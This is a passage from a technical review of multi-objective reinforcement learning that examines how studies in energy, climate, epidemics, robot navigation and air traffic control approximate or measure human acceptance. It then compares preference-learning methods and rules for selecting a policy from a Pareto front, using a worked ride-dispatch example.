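The word "satisfaction" appears in a study of several devices at once, where the proxy is weaker. Gupta, Bhambri and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning based approach for User-Centric Power Optimization*, used half-hourly records from real homes. Their agent controls a furnace, a washing machine, a fridge, a heater and the kitchen lights. The simulated user is satisfied when the devices are in the same state as in the records. Averaged over the devices, the rewards are

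energy reward = recorded power − chosen power

satisfaction reward = −|chosen power − recorded power|

The paper prints the satisfaction formula without the minus sign, which would reward the agent for ignoring the user. This is presumably a slip.

Even with the sign restored, the two rewards are nearly the same quantity. If the agent cuts a device's power by 100 watts, it gains 100 on energy and loses 100 on satisfaction. With the weights that Gupta and colleagues found best, 0.3 for energy and 0.1 for satisfaction, each such cut adds 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 20 to the weighted reward. To maximize immediate reward, the agent should therefore turn every device down as far as possible. If satisfaction had the larger weight, the agent should change nothing. No choice of weights makes a moderate saving better than both extremes.

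In the experiments, the combined policies fell between the extremes, both in power use and in the number of devices whose setting differed from the record. The formulas don't explain this, so it may reflect incomplete learning. The study tried about 2,300 combinations of weights and learning settings and kept the best one, rather than computing a Pareto front, so the importance of satisfaction was a tuning parameter.

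Past settings may also not reflect what people want. The paper opens with the problem of people leaving lights on and forgetting to turn off their televisions, but a controller that switched off a forgotten light would lose satisfaction points for doing so.

### Climate policy

The climate case has the most stakeholders and the least direct measure of their acceptance. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present JUSTICE, a simulator that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the resulting damage. Twelve agents each represent a large region of the world. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how much of its emissions to cut and how much of its output to save and invest. All twelve then receive the same two rewards:

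climate reward = 1 / global temperature rise

economic reward = sum of the net output of all regions

The learning method trains policies for 100 sets of weights and keeps those that no other policy dominates. Across ten random seeds, 22 policies remained. One compromise policy does slightly better on both temperature and output than the solution from RICE50+, an established single-objective model. Warming still reaches about 3.5 °C by 2300 under this policy.

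These objectives cover the world as a whole, and no region has its own reward, so the simulator's twelve agents behave like one team that has already agreed on its goals. If a policy adds $2 trillion to a rich region's output and takes $1 trillion from a poor region's, the economic reward rises by $1 trillion for every agent, including the one that represents the poor region. That region's government would be unlikely to agree to such a policy.

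Biswas and colleagues examined fairness only after training, using the Gini index of emissions, which is 0 when all regions emit the same amount and 1 when inequality is greatest. The compromise policy had the lowest average index of the three policies they examined closely. Under RICE50+, the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. A low index is a poor sign of acceptance, however, because the index counts each region once, whatever its population, and ignores the cost of cutting emissions. The researchers say that fair policy design needs separate equity objectives. They also call the shared reward a simplification and leave studies with climate negotiators to future work.

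### Comparing the proxies

None of these papers reports asking the people affected whether the proxy matched their experience. Some of the researchers knew the setting well. The Belgian team included epidemiologists, and employees of grid operators co-wrote both grid studies. Their expertise helps in choosing sensible objectives, but it doesn't replace asking the people affected, such as those who work the night shift.

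Multiplying a proxy reward by a positive constant stretches the Pareto front without changing which policies are on it, but it can affect which of them a method finds. The Belgian study scaled hospitalisations by 10,000 and burden by 100, so a gap of 10,000 hospitalisations presumably counted as much as a gap of 100 units of burden when the method decided which episodes to keep. Weights also depend on units, so a household can't interpret a comfort weight of 0.65 without knowing how the designers normalised comfort and cost.

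Thresholds are a bigger problem because they can remove policies from the front. Suppose the dispatch firm replaced acceptance scores of at least 60 with 1 and lower scores with 0. A and B would both score 0, so A would dominate B. C and D would both score 1, so C would dominate D. The front would shrink from four policies to two, and drivers would never hear about D, the option they like best. The comfort reward for the water heater and the switching reward for the grid both have this kind of threshold.

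A curved scale can reverse a ranking. One climate path might have warming of 1.5 °C for half the period and 4 °C for the other half, while another stays at 2.5 °C. The first is hotter on average, at 2.75 °C, but its average climate reward is 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the second. This is because the reward divides by temperature, so the cool years raise the average more than the hot years lower it. If both paths had the same economic output, the hotter one would dominate.

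| Study | Proxy | How it could rise while acceptance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reymond and colleagues | Few missed contacts | Infections spread, so the formula counts fewer contacts |
| Lautenbacher and colleagues | Few switching actions | The agent saves its switches for a late burst |
| Marot and colleagues | Timely alarms on a limited budget | False alarms go unpunished if there is no blackout |
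| Ibrahim and colleagues | Hours with warm water | The water runs cold only when someone needs it |
| Gupta and colleagues | Closeness to past settings | The controller preserves habits people want to change |
| Biswas and colleagues | Equal emissions, checked after training | Poorer regions pay more for the same cuts |

Of these stand-ins, the number of cold draws seems closest to something a person would complain about. The attention budget is crude, but it is the only one in which earlier demands on a person limit what the agent can ask later. Equality of emissions is the furthest from acceptance, because a government could reject a policy that scores perfectly on it.

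### Why researchers use proxies anyway

The strongest practical reason for using simulations is that these agents can't feasibly be trained on real people. The Belgian agent trained for 300,000 simulated weeks, or more than 5,700 years of restrictions, and no government could ethically have tried its early, random policies on citizens. Even a rough proxy for acceptance lets researchers discard policies that are bad for everyone before asking people about the rest.

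A proxy also gives the same outcome the same score every time, so a difference between two policies can't come from a respondent's mood. Other teams can rerun the experiments with a different formula, and the grid and climate studies have made their code public for this purpose.

Anyone can also inspect a formula. Most of the weaknesses described here are visible in a few lines of mathematics, while finding out why a driver gave a shift 50 points instead of 60 is much harder. A parent who thinks a missed school day matters more than a missed evening in a bar can point to the term in the Belgian formula that treats contacts alike and ask for a different one.

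Repeating a biased measurement doesn't remove the bias, but judging each policy on a second measure that the agent was not trained on can reveal it. The count of infections exposed the Belgian policies that exploited the end date, and the count of cold draws showed that the hours of warm water were a poor measure. The Belgian team could also check its measure of social burden, for instance by scoring its policies again with missed school days counted double. If the order of the policies changed, the government would know that its choice depended on a value judgement in the formula.

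## Studies that measure acceptance in people

Missed school days and cold showers are designers' guesses about what people mind. Researchers can instead base the acceptance reward on when people intervene or what they say they prefer. Few studies do this, and several of them use programs to simulate the people.

### Overrides as feedback

In *Learning from Conflicting MDP and Human Reinforcements*, Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues trained a controller to choose when an office espresso machine should be on. Leaving it on all night wastes electricity, but users are inconvenienced if it is off when they want coffee. One reward is based on energy use, which a meter can record. The other comes from users and is always negative, because the researchers reasoned that people rarely praise a machine for working. Someone who finds the machine off can switch it on by hand and wait for the water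 to heat, and the controller treats each override as a complaint.

Earlier methods, such as one called TAMER, assumed that human feedback and the task reward favour the same behaviour, so feedback simply speeds up learning. Here the two conflict, and the controller has to weight one against the other. Two sets of weights produced two schedules:

| | Always on | User-oriented | Energy-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
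| Time on per day | 24 h | 8 h | 2 h 50 min |
| Cost per year (€) | 578.56 | 192.86 | 68.25 |
| Manual overrides | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The energy-oriented schedule needs few overrides because it covers the busiest times. If the overrides are daily averages, which the paper doesn't state, the user-oriented schedule costs about €125 more a year and avoids about 330 overrides, or 38 cents per override avoided. An office could discuss whether that is worth paying.

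The paper also doesn't say whether the overrides came from people using the machine as it learned or from recorded data. Overrides became rarer during learning. If people were using the machine at the time, this may be because the schedule improved, but it may also be because people gave up and went elsewhere for coffee. The controller would score their absence as satisfaction, since they would no longer override anything.

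### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most unpopular decisions don't come with an override button. People also find it easier to compare two things than to rate one, so researchers often show them two short recordings and ask which they prefer. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, links the answers to a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two recordings,

probability of preferring the first = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

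With equal totals, the probability is 0.5. With totals of 2 and 1, it is 0.73.

The rewards are unknown at first, so a neural network estimates one for each step and a program adds them up over each recording. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's answer. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose the first recording and 1.31 if they chose the second. Adjusting the network to reduce the total penalty produces a reward model, which can score behaviour that nobody has judged. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on these scores.

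This greatly reduces the human effort, since the dispatch firm would have needed 760 days to collect enough ratings for direct training. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to move through a simulated crowd with 1,500 comparisons from ten real people, all students or professionals in robotics. The raters compared segments of about 15 seconds. The researchers also steered the robot through 500 demonstrations so that the raters would see some competent behaviour among its early attempts.

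The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This causes trouble when the reward is supposed to represent acceptance. The model can learn that drivers prefer policy C to policy B, but not whether they would tolerate either. An acceptance floor of 60 therefore has no meaning on this scale. To set a floor, the firm would need a reference point, such as a shift that drivers have separately described as just acceptable.

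Second, when a model pools many people's answers, the fitted difference between two options reflects how far people agree, not how much they care. If 95 per cent of drivers prefer the walk to the van to be slightly shorter, the difference is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If 60 per cent strongly object to losing their Sundays and 40 per cent don't mind, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The shorter walk then counts about seven times as much as the Sundays.

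### Keeping the designer's reward separate

The robot's raters gave one overall preference, so the single learned reward does not show any trade-off they made between progress and politeness. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) keep a baseline reward, which the designer writes in advance, as a separate objective. They train a policy on the baseline, ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and use the answers to train a reward estimator. They aim to produce Pareto-optimal policies that include behaviour people prefer. The preferences came from real people in a user study on social navigation.

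The baseline narrows the range of policies, so the questions can focus on cases where people's opinions matter most. A dispatch firm could use delivery times as the baseline and ask drivers to compare only plans that deliver on time. But drivers then can't express a preference for a plan the baseline has excluded.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) begins with expert demonstrations. For each expert, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain that expert's demonstrations. Comparisons are then needed only to find the weights on these reward functions. The method assigns a probability to each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula after every comparison.

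One answer can change which dispatch policy the agent chooses. With scores divided by ten, B is (9, 5) and D is (6, 8). In this example, the weight on performance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, so it averages 0.6 and the agent starts with B. At 0.8, B scores 8.2 and D scores 6.4, so the probability of someone preferring D is 14 per cent. At 0.4, B scores 6.6 and D scores 7.2, and the probability is 65 per cent. If the person picks D, the probability that the weight is 0.4 rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and the average weight falls to 0.47. The agent then switches to D, because D scores higher than B when the weight is below 0.5.

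The method looks for pairs whose comparison will remove the most uncertainty. In one test, the agent could escort six lost people to safety or spend its time at a fire extinguisher. After ten comparisons, it was saving all six people but spending less time on the fire. After 25, it came close to the desired trade-off.

In this test, a program rather than a person produced the 50 demonstrations and answered every question. It always preferred the recording with more people saved and broke ties by time at the extinguisher. Real people get tired and contradict themselves, so they would probably need more than 25 comparisons. The final policy maximises a weighted sum, so no number of comparisons would lead this method to C.

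### When people disagree

If half the drivers prefer early shifts and half prefer late ones, a reward model fitted to their pooled answers gives both shifts the same reward, although hardly any driver values them equally. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting a separate reward model for each "teacher", the person or program that answers the questions. It then trains a set of policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers.

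In the main experiments, the teachers were programs with conflicting goals. For a simulated running robot, one teacher preferred speed and the other preferred a slow, energy-efficient gait. Agents trained on pooled answers, or on the average of the learned rewards, made little progress. LEMUR's advantage over PbMORL, an earlier method that learns several rewards from pooled answers, was less consistent. On a hopping task, LEMUR had a hypervolume of 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for PbMORL, but on the other three tasks the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

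Each scripted teacher answered 3,900 questions by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies in the running task. In a test with real people, Adikari and colleagues acted as the two teachers and answered 200 questions each in under 30 minutes. At that pace, 3,900 answers would take almost ten hours. Following written instructions, one teacher preferred fast running and the other preferred calm, low-effort motion. Training on each teacher's answers alone produced a bounding stride for the first and a low crouch for the second, while LEMUR's set included a compromise. The test shows that human answers can train the system, but these teachers knew the method and played assigned roles. The researchers say the next step is a larger study with independent participants.

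In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into groups, because an organisation such as a firm with 500 drivers would struggle to fit a model for each person. Each person compares two behaviours on every named value, such as safety or comfort, and says which they prefer overall. The value comparisons train one shared reward per value. The overall preferences determine the groups, and each group gets its own weights and policy.

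All the people were simulated. One society had 15 firefighters, who balanced professionalism against saving lives at all costs, and the other had 28 agents with different priorities for a car's progress, safety and comfort. On average, the learned groups reproduced 96.8 per cent of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8 per cent of the car agents'. The firefighters were given five sets of weights, but the method found four groups in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two.

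Such an average can hide a person whom the groups don't represent. The average would also be 90.8 per cent if the model reproduced 92.5 per cent of the preferences of 27 agents but only 45 per cent of the last agent's, which is worse than chance. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. That would be a risky assumption in dispatch, because earlier studies of task allocation found that people disagree about what "fair" means. The simulated agents were designed to fit the model's assumptions, so the experiments can't show whether drivers fit them.

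Sometimes a person reasonably refuses to choose. A driver comparing B and D may say only that one gets the deliveries done and the other is easier to live with. Many methods discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "incomparable" to the possible answers, alongside preferring the first option, preferring the second and finding them equal. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's leads over the second on two objectives. For one convenient setting of the model's sensitivity to conflict, the four scores are

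first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

equal: α

incomparable: |δ₁ − δ₂| / 2 + β

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these powers for all four answers. The constants α and β reflect how readily a person answers "equal" or "incomparable". With the policies' scores again divided by ten, B leads D by 3 on performance and trails it by 3 on acceptance. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, the probability of "incomparable" is 85 per cent. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that adds the two objectives would predict an even split between B and D, as it would for two identical policies.

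Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, the fitting problem isn't convex for any model that meets their basic requirements, so the search may settle on a solution that isn't the best. Their formula also treats both objectives alike, so the answers alone aren't enough to tell which learned reward is acceptance. A firm that measures delivery times directly could work out which is which. These theorems concern people who answer "incomparable" because the objectives conflict, but a driver may also give that answer because the question is confusing or the next job is due.

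### A robot among pedestrians

Wang and colleagues also tested their robot with ten participants, eight men and two women with an average age of 22, split into two groups. Each group crossed an open area with the robot in three scenarios. The robot used three different controllers in each scenario, for a total of 18 tests across both groups. One controller used the full method, one left out the demonstrations and early exploration, and one, called SARL, had learned from a handwritten reward. Participants didn't know which controller was running. After each test, they rated the robot for comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

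The full method had a clear advantage on both ratings among participants who had been within 60 centimetres of the robot for more than two seconds. The others tended to give all three controllers middling comfort scores, apparently because they had experienced too little to judge. A firm would have the same problem if it surveyed every employee about a policy that affects only a few drivers.

A safety rule makes the comparison less convincing. To protect the hardware, the robot had to stop whenever a controller requested a turn of more than 90 degrees. The researchers say handwritten rewards can lead robots to make frequent 180-degree turns, and one participant complained that SARL's sudden stops were annoying. Some of the dislike may therefore have been a reaction to the safety rule.

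The simulated results have a different weakness. In a crowd of ten, the full method spent 2.5 per cent of the time within 0.3 metres of someone, compared with 17.2 per cent for SARL. But SARL's reward penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, so it did not discourage distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres. The human ratings don't have this problem, since participants judged the whole encounter.

### Competence in air traffic control

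Professionals can judge a system more strictly than a passer-by can. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic training course at NATS, which trains UK controllers under the aviation regulator's requirements, to test two programs. Neither program used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. In each round, a program handled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises. A real instructor graded each exercise on a four-point scale and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then gave the overall verdicts.

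| Program and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The developers used the written feedback to revise Hawk between the two rounds. For example, after the assessor criticised its short-term planning, they changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

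The safety verdicts are the most useful result for reward design. The assessor noted that aircraft had kept the required distance apart under both programs, so a reward that counted only violations of this distance would have given both the maximum score. The programs failed because controllers must *ensure* separation, so that aircraft remain safe even if the weather changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor listed six failures to do this for Hawk.

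The researchers also checked whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by programs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance but short of full agreement. They agreed about as closely when grading programs as when grading trainees.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the programs are competent, not that controllers would accept them. Nobody in these tests had to decide whether to follow the programs' advice, and the assessment excluded communication and human factors. A working controller might reject a competent program because it interrupts at bad moments, or follow a poor one because there is no time to check it.

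In the first round, instructors graded Hawk higher than Falcon for controlling because they recognised its techniques. This suggests that controllers may also be more willing to accept advice that resembles their own way of working than equally safe advice that doesn't. To test this, researchers would have to offer controllers equally safe solutions in their own style and in a colleague's, and record which they follow.

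### Advice in grid control rooms

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) attribute the limited acceptability of the usual decision tools for electricity grids to their neglect of operators' experience and preferred ways of thinking. They also warn about the opposite problem, in which operators rely on persuasive recommendations and gradually lose the expertise they need when the system fails. The paper is a proposal by researchers at the French grid company RTE and does not report a trial.

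*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed by a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool uses multi-objective optimisation to find a range of options and shows evidence for and against each. It is meant to draw on control-room operators' expertise and avoid their relying on it too much or too little.

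Offering operators a list of options makes acceptance harder to measure, because an operator who chooses the third option hasn't refused anything. A trial could ask operators to write down their intended action before they see the options, then record whether they change it and whether the change helps. Deployment alone is weak evidence that operators accept a tool, since a company may adopt one that its operators ignore.

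### How many people, and for how long

Ten participants are enough to reveal an obvious fault in a robot but not to check whether a policy meets an acceptance floor. Suppose the dispatch firm requires 60 per cent of its drivers to accept a policy, and eight out of ten drivers in a trial do. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the firm can't tell whether it has met its requirement. Estimating a share of about 60 per cent to within five percentage points would take about 370 people chosen at random from a large workforce. The robot study provides even less information than ten independent participants would, because members of each group shared the same encounters.

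How researchers recruit people can matter more than how many they recruit. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) tested an online game for ranking policy objectives, and 50 of the 71 people who gave feedback came from the project's own meetings and partner groups. A dispatch firm that asked for volunteers might hear mainly from drivers who like new technology, or from those with a grievance.

A short trial can overstate or understate how well people will accept a system in the long run. People may overlook faults in something new that would annoy them after a month, or dislike a better routine during the week they spend learning it. Even the month that drivers spent with the speed-limiting pedal seemed too short. Pedestrians who cross a hall with a robot a few times can report only a first impression.

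Ratings and behaviour also need checking against each other. The espresso study counted overrides without asking users what they thought, while the robot study collected opinions from people who had agreed to walk near the robot. A dispatch firm could let drivers rate every shift and swap any shift without penalty. If drivers gave a policy high ratings but kept swapping the shifts it assigned, the firm would know that a reward model trained on the ratings did not fully capture what drivers accept.

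## Choosing one policy from the front

Even if the dispatch firm trusts its scores, it still has to choose which policy to run. Its options, with performance listed first and acceptance second, are A (100, 20), B (90, 50), C (70, 62) and D (60, 80). Several selection rules seem reasonable but lead to different choices.

### Five rules and what they assume

Two of the rules below need both objectives on the same scale. Rescaling turns each objective's worst value on the front into 0 and its best into 1, so B becomes (0.75, 0.5). The ideal point (1, 1) combines the best performance with the best acceptance, and the worst point is (0, 0).

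| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum, 0.6 on performance | 68 | 74 | 66.8 | 68 | B |
| Best performance with acceptance of at least 60 | fails | fails | 70 | 60 | C |
| Largest product | 2,000 | 4,500 | 4,340 | 4,800 | D |
| Smallest distance to the ideal point | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | B |
| Largest distance from the worst point | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 | A or D |

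Choosing the policy closest to the best point selects the compromise B, whereas choosing the policy farthest from the worst point leaves a tie between the two extremes.

Each rule contains a value judgement. A weight of 0.6 on performance makes one point of performance worth 1.5 points of acceptance, however unhappy the drivers already are. An acceptance floor of 60 rules out a policy that scores 59, however well it performs, and acceptance above 60 matters only for choosing between policies that perform equally well.

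The product rule compares percentage changes. Moving from B to D cuts performance by a third but raises acceptance by 60 per cent, so the product rises. This comparison is only meaningful if a score of zero means no acceptance at all. If the same survey answers were recorded on a scale that started at 20 instead of 0, B would score 90 × 70 = 6,300 and D 60 × 100 = 6,000, and the rule would choose B.

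The distance rules treat the full range of performance, 40 points, as equal to the full range of acceptance, 60 points. One point of performance is therefore worth 1.5 points of acceptance before squaring, the same rate as with the weight of 0.6. This time the rate comes from the policies on the list rather than from anyone's choice, so it can change when the list changes.

Another common choice is the *knee point*, a policy from which any further gain on one objective requires a disproportionate loss on the other. On the rescaled front, B is the knee. Moving to A gains 0.25 on performance and loses 0.5 on acceptance, while moving to D gains 0.5 on acceptance and loses 0.75 on performance. In the original units, however, moving from B to D is an even trade of 30 points of performance for 30 of acceptance. The knee rule selects a policy by the shape of the front, and drivers may well think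 that D's gain in acceptance justifies its loss in performance. Parisi, Blank and colleagues, in *Local-utopia Policy Selection for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a knee may not match what the user wants and that some fronts have none.

Parisi and colleagues also give an example of why it is hard to say which rule is better. Someone wants a "reasonable trade-off" among three policies with scores of (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). Choosing the policy closest to the ideal point gives (0.8, 0.2). They say that equal weights would select one of the extremes, but all three policies tie at 0.5, so equal weights can't decide between them. Without knowing more about the person's goal, we can't call either rule wrong.

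### Naming a target

People often find it easier to say what result they want than to set weights. In the method Parisi and colleagues propose, the user sets a target for each objective, and these targets together are called the local utopia. The method finds the policy closest to the local utopia on the rescaled front, collects the other policies within a chosen distance of that policy, and applies a further rule to pick from this neighbourhood.

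Suppose the firm and its drivers ask for a performance of 80 and an acceptance of 68, or (0.5, 0.8) after rescaling. No policy achieves this, and the closest is C, at a distance of 0.27. Choosing the closest policy has an advantage here, because no weighted sum can select C. If the search includes policies within 0.6 of C, it also finds B and D.

One further rule divides the total gain relative to C by the total loss. B gains 0.5 on performance and loses 0.2 on acceptance, a ratio of 2.5, while D's ratio is 1.2, so the rule picks B. A variant multiplies each gain and loss by the target value for that objective. This changes the ratios to about 1.6 for B and 1.9 for D, so the variant picks D. C has no gain or loss relative to itself, so its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. As written, neither rule can choose C while another policy is in range, even though C was closest to what people asked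 for.

Parisi and colleagues tested the first step without the further rules. On a front of 333 policies for managing a water reservoir, 280 targets led to 121 different policies. Weighted sums found only 43, and 60 sets of weights all led to the same policy. The Tchebycheff function found 108. On a harder mathematical test problem with 136 solutions, targets found 89, weighted sums 34 and Tchebycheff 87. These counts measure how much of the front a person could reach. But the researchers generated all the preferences from a grid, so no one chose a policy or said whether the result suited them.

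### Grouping similar policies

Some people have no target in mind and would rather look through the options. This is tedious with 100 policies, and the scores may leave out what matters most. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups policies by how they behave as well as by their average returns.

To describe behaviour, the method runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five situations where the choice of action matters most, measured by the difference in expected return between the best and worst actions. On a motorway, an empty stretch of road would score low, and a car braking just ahead would score high. An algorithm then searches for ways to group the policies so that those in each group have similar returns and similar important situations. It offers several groupings, some based more on returns and others more on behaviour.

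The main example is a simulated motorway with 12 policies. All of them avoid collisions, so the remaining trade-off is between driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Agreement between groups based on returns and groups based on behaviour was mostly close to what chance would produce. For example, three of the fastest policies had similar returns, but two overtook readily while the third stayed behind the car in front.

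Similarly, two dispatch policies could both score (90, 50) even though one gives every driver an occasional long pick-up and the other gives the same few drivers long pick-ups all week. The method might still miss this difference because it describes behaviour by the important situations a policy reaches and leaves out the actions taken in them, so two policies that act differently in the same five situations would look identical.

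Osika and colleagues compared their groupings with those of a standard method that uses only returns or only behaviour. They scored each collection of groupings by its hypervolume, which here measures how well the groupings separate policies on both criteria. Their method scored much higher in one environment (2.45 against 1.75), but the scores differed by at most 0.07 in the other three. For people without technical training, they suggest showing one representative policy from each group. The researchers themselves interpreted the videos of the policies and left a user study to future work, so it isn't known whether the groups would help anyone choose.

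### Asking questions during training

A method can also collect preferences during training and then focus on policies the person seems to like. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) first train a varied set of policies before collecting any preferences. They found that asking at the very start was ineffective, probably because the early policies were too poor to reveal what the person wanted.

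The method then shows the person two policies, and the person says which is better or that they are equally good. A statistical model uses the answers to predict how much the person would like any outcome. Later questions favour policies that the person is predicted to like, that have uncertain predictions or that have rarely been shown. After each answer, the method shifts the training weights towards those of the best-liked policies and trains again.

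The tests used 40 questions, but with a preset target in place of a human decision maker, such as a return of 10,000 on one objective. For a simulated humanoid robot, with speed as the only preference, the new method's best policy was 2.36 away from the target. Two methods that learn the whole front without questions got within 3.80 and 4.72, and MORAL, Peschl and colleagues' method for learning weights from comparisons, got within 5.60. For the running half-cheetah robot, the distances were almost identical, at 7.541 for the new method and 7.554 and 7.542 for the two methods that use no questions. Twenty questions generally worked about as well as 40, but 10 gave worse results on some tasks.

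These targets make the problem easier than it would be in dispatch, because it is easier to learn that someone cares only about speed than to learn how much speed they would give up for a quieter week. Li and Guo also tried preferences split roughly 70 to 30 and mostly found policies with the intended bias, though the results for a simulated ant favoured one objective too strongly. Like MORAL, the standard version relies on weighted sums, so it can't produce C.

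Drivers may also take much longer than a program to answer forty questions. If they had to work for a week under each of the two policies in a question before answering, the forty questions would take 80 weeks. Drivers could answer faster from written descriptions of a typical shift, but they would then be judging the descriptions rather than the policies.

Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft, narrows the search more strictly. At each stage, the user picks a favourite from the policies found so far. The algorithm then trains only policies whose score z on each objective is at or above a lower bound:

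lower bound = z − δ√|z|, where z is the favourite's score

With δ set to 1, a user who picks B allows performance to fall to about 80.5 and acceptance to about 42.9. This excludes C and D from further training. The user can still go back to a policy outside these bounds, but only if the algorithm has already found it.

Zeng measured how many training steps the method took, with and without questions, to beat a preset target. A program chose the policy closest to the target at each stage. Each entry gives the average steps in millions over five runs, with the number of runs that timed out in brackets.

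| Task and target | With choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, balanced | 2.4 (0) | 2.0 (0) |
| Mountain car, mainly speed | 2.9 (0) | no result (5) |
| Mountain car, mainly fuel | 1.6 (0) | 3.1 (2) |
| Half-cheetah, balanced | 3.8 (2) | 1.7 (0) |
| Half-cheetah, mainly speed | 6.2 (4) | 2.7 (1) |
| Half-cheetah, mainly low effort | 3.1 (0) | 6.5 (4) |

The interactive method was faster for three of the four skewed targets and slower for both balanced ones. Zeng attributes the failures to local optima, where no small change to the policies helps although better policies exist elsewhere. The bounds prevent the algorithm from escaping them through exploration, and the simulated user keeps choosing the same policy. A real person might notice the lack of progress and try something else.

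Five runs per entry are too few to be conclusive, but the method helped most when the user mainly wanted one objective. A firm that wants a compromise between performance and acceptance, such as B or C, is closer to the balanced cases, where narrowing the search slowed the algorithm and, on the half-cheetah, sometimes prevented it from reaching the target.

### Learning from what people do

Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management*, infer weights from the user's behaviour, so the user doesn't have to answer questions. In their example, a washing machine must run for two hours a day. Running it before 7 a.m. earns comfort points because the clothes are ready in the morning, while running it around midday saves money by using solar power.

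One method first trains an agent that can act on any set of weights. It then records the agent's total rewards under many different weights and trains a second network to estimate the weights from those totals. When a new user's behaviour produces similar totals, the second network estimates that user's weights.

| Simulated user's washing times | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|
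| 2–4 a.m. | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 10–11 a.m. and 2–3 p.m. | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 6–7 a.m. and 10–11 a.m. | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The ordering is sensible, but the first user was programmed to care only about comfort and still received a weight of 0.26 on cost. Lu and colleagues trained agents on these weights and ran them on a week of data. The first user's agent spent slightly less than the user but lost one of 18 comfort points. The third user's agent spent less than the user and scored 14 comfort points to the user's 12.

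All three users followed fixed rules, and comfort was calculated with the researchers' own formula. Real people's behaviour also depends on what they are able to do. If a block of flats banned washing at night, every resident would appear to care mainly about money. Likewise, the ride-hailing drivers who accepted requests for fear of removal would appear to like long pick-ups. Inferring weights from behaviour therefore seems safest when people can easily act differently.

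An agent can also keep learning a user's preferences after deployment. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent from *AI apology* (Harland et al., 2023) that learns a set of policies in advance and starts with one of them. After each action, it observes how the user reacts. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better.

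Vamplew and colleagues describe the mechanism but include no test results. In dispatch, the agent would have to work out what a driver was unhappy about, since a driver who is angry about a traffic jam is not objecting to policy B. It would also need to be careful about switching everyone's policy because of one person's reaction, or drivers who complain often could end up choosing for those who don't complain.

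### More than one group

So far, each policy has had a single acceptance score. Suppose C's score of 62 is the average of two equally large groups, day drivers at 96 and night drivers at 28, and that drivers refuse to work under any policy they score below 40. The night drivers would then refuse to work under C, even though its average is above the floor of 60.

Two other rosters, G and H, have the same performance as C. The table compares the three on acceptance.

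| | Day drivers | Night drivers | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96 | 28 | 62 | 51.8 | 28 |
| G | 70 | 44 | 57 | 55.5 | 44 |
| H | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A front based on average acceptance would exclude G and H, because C performs equally well and has a higher average. The firm would discard both rosters that the night drivers found tolerable before anyone chose. Separate acceptance objectives for the two groups would keep C, G and H on the front.

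The last three columns are special cases of the *generalised p-mean*, which combines the scores x of N groups into one number:

p-mean = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N]^(1/p)

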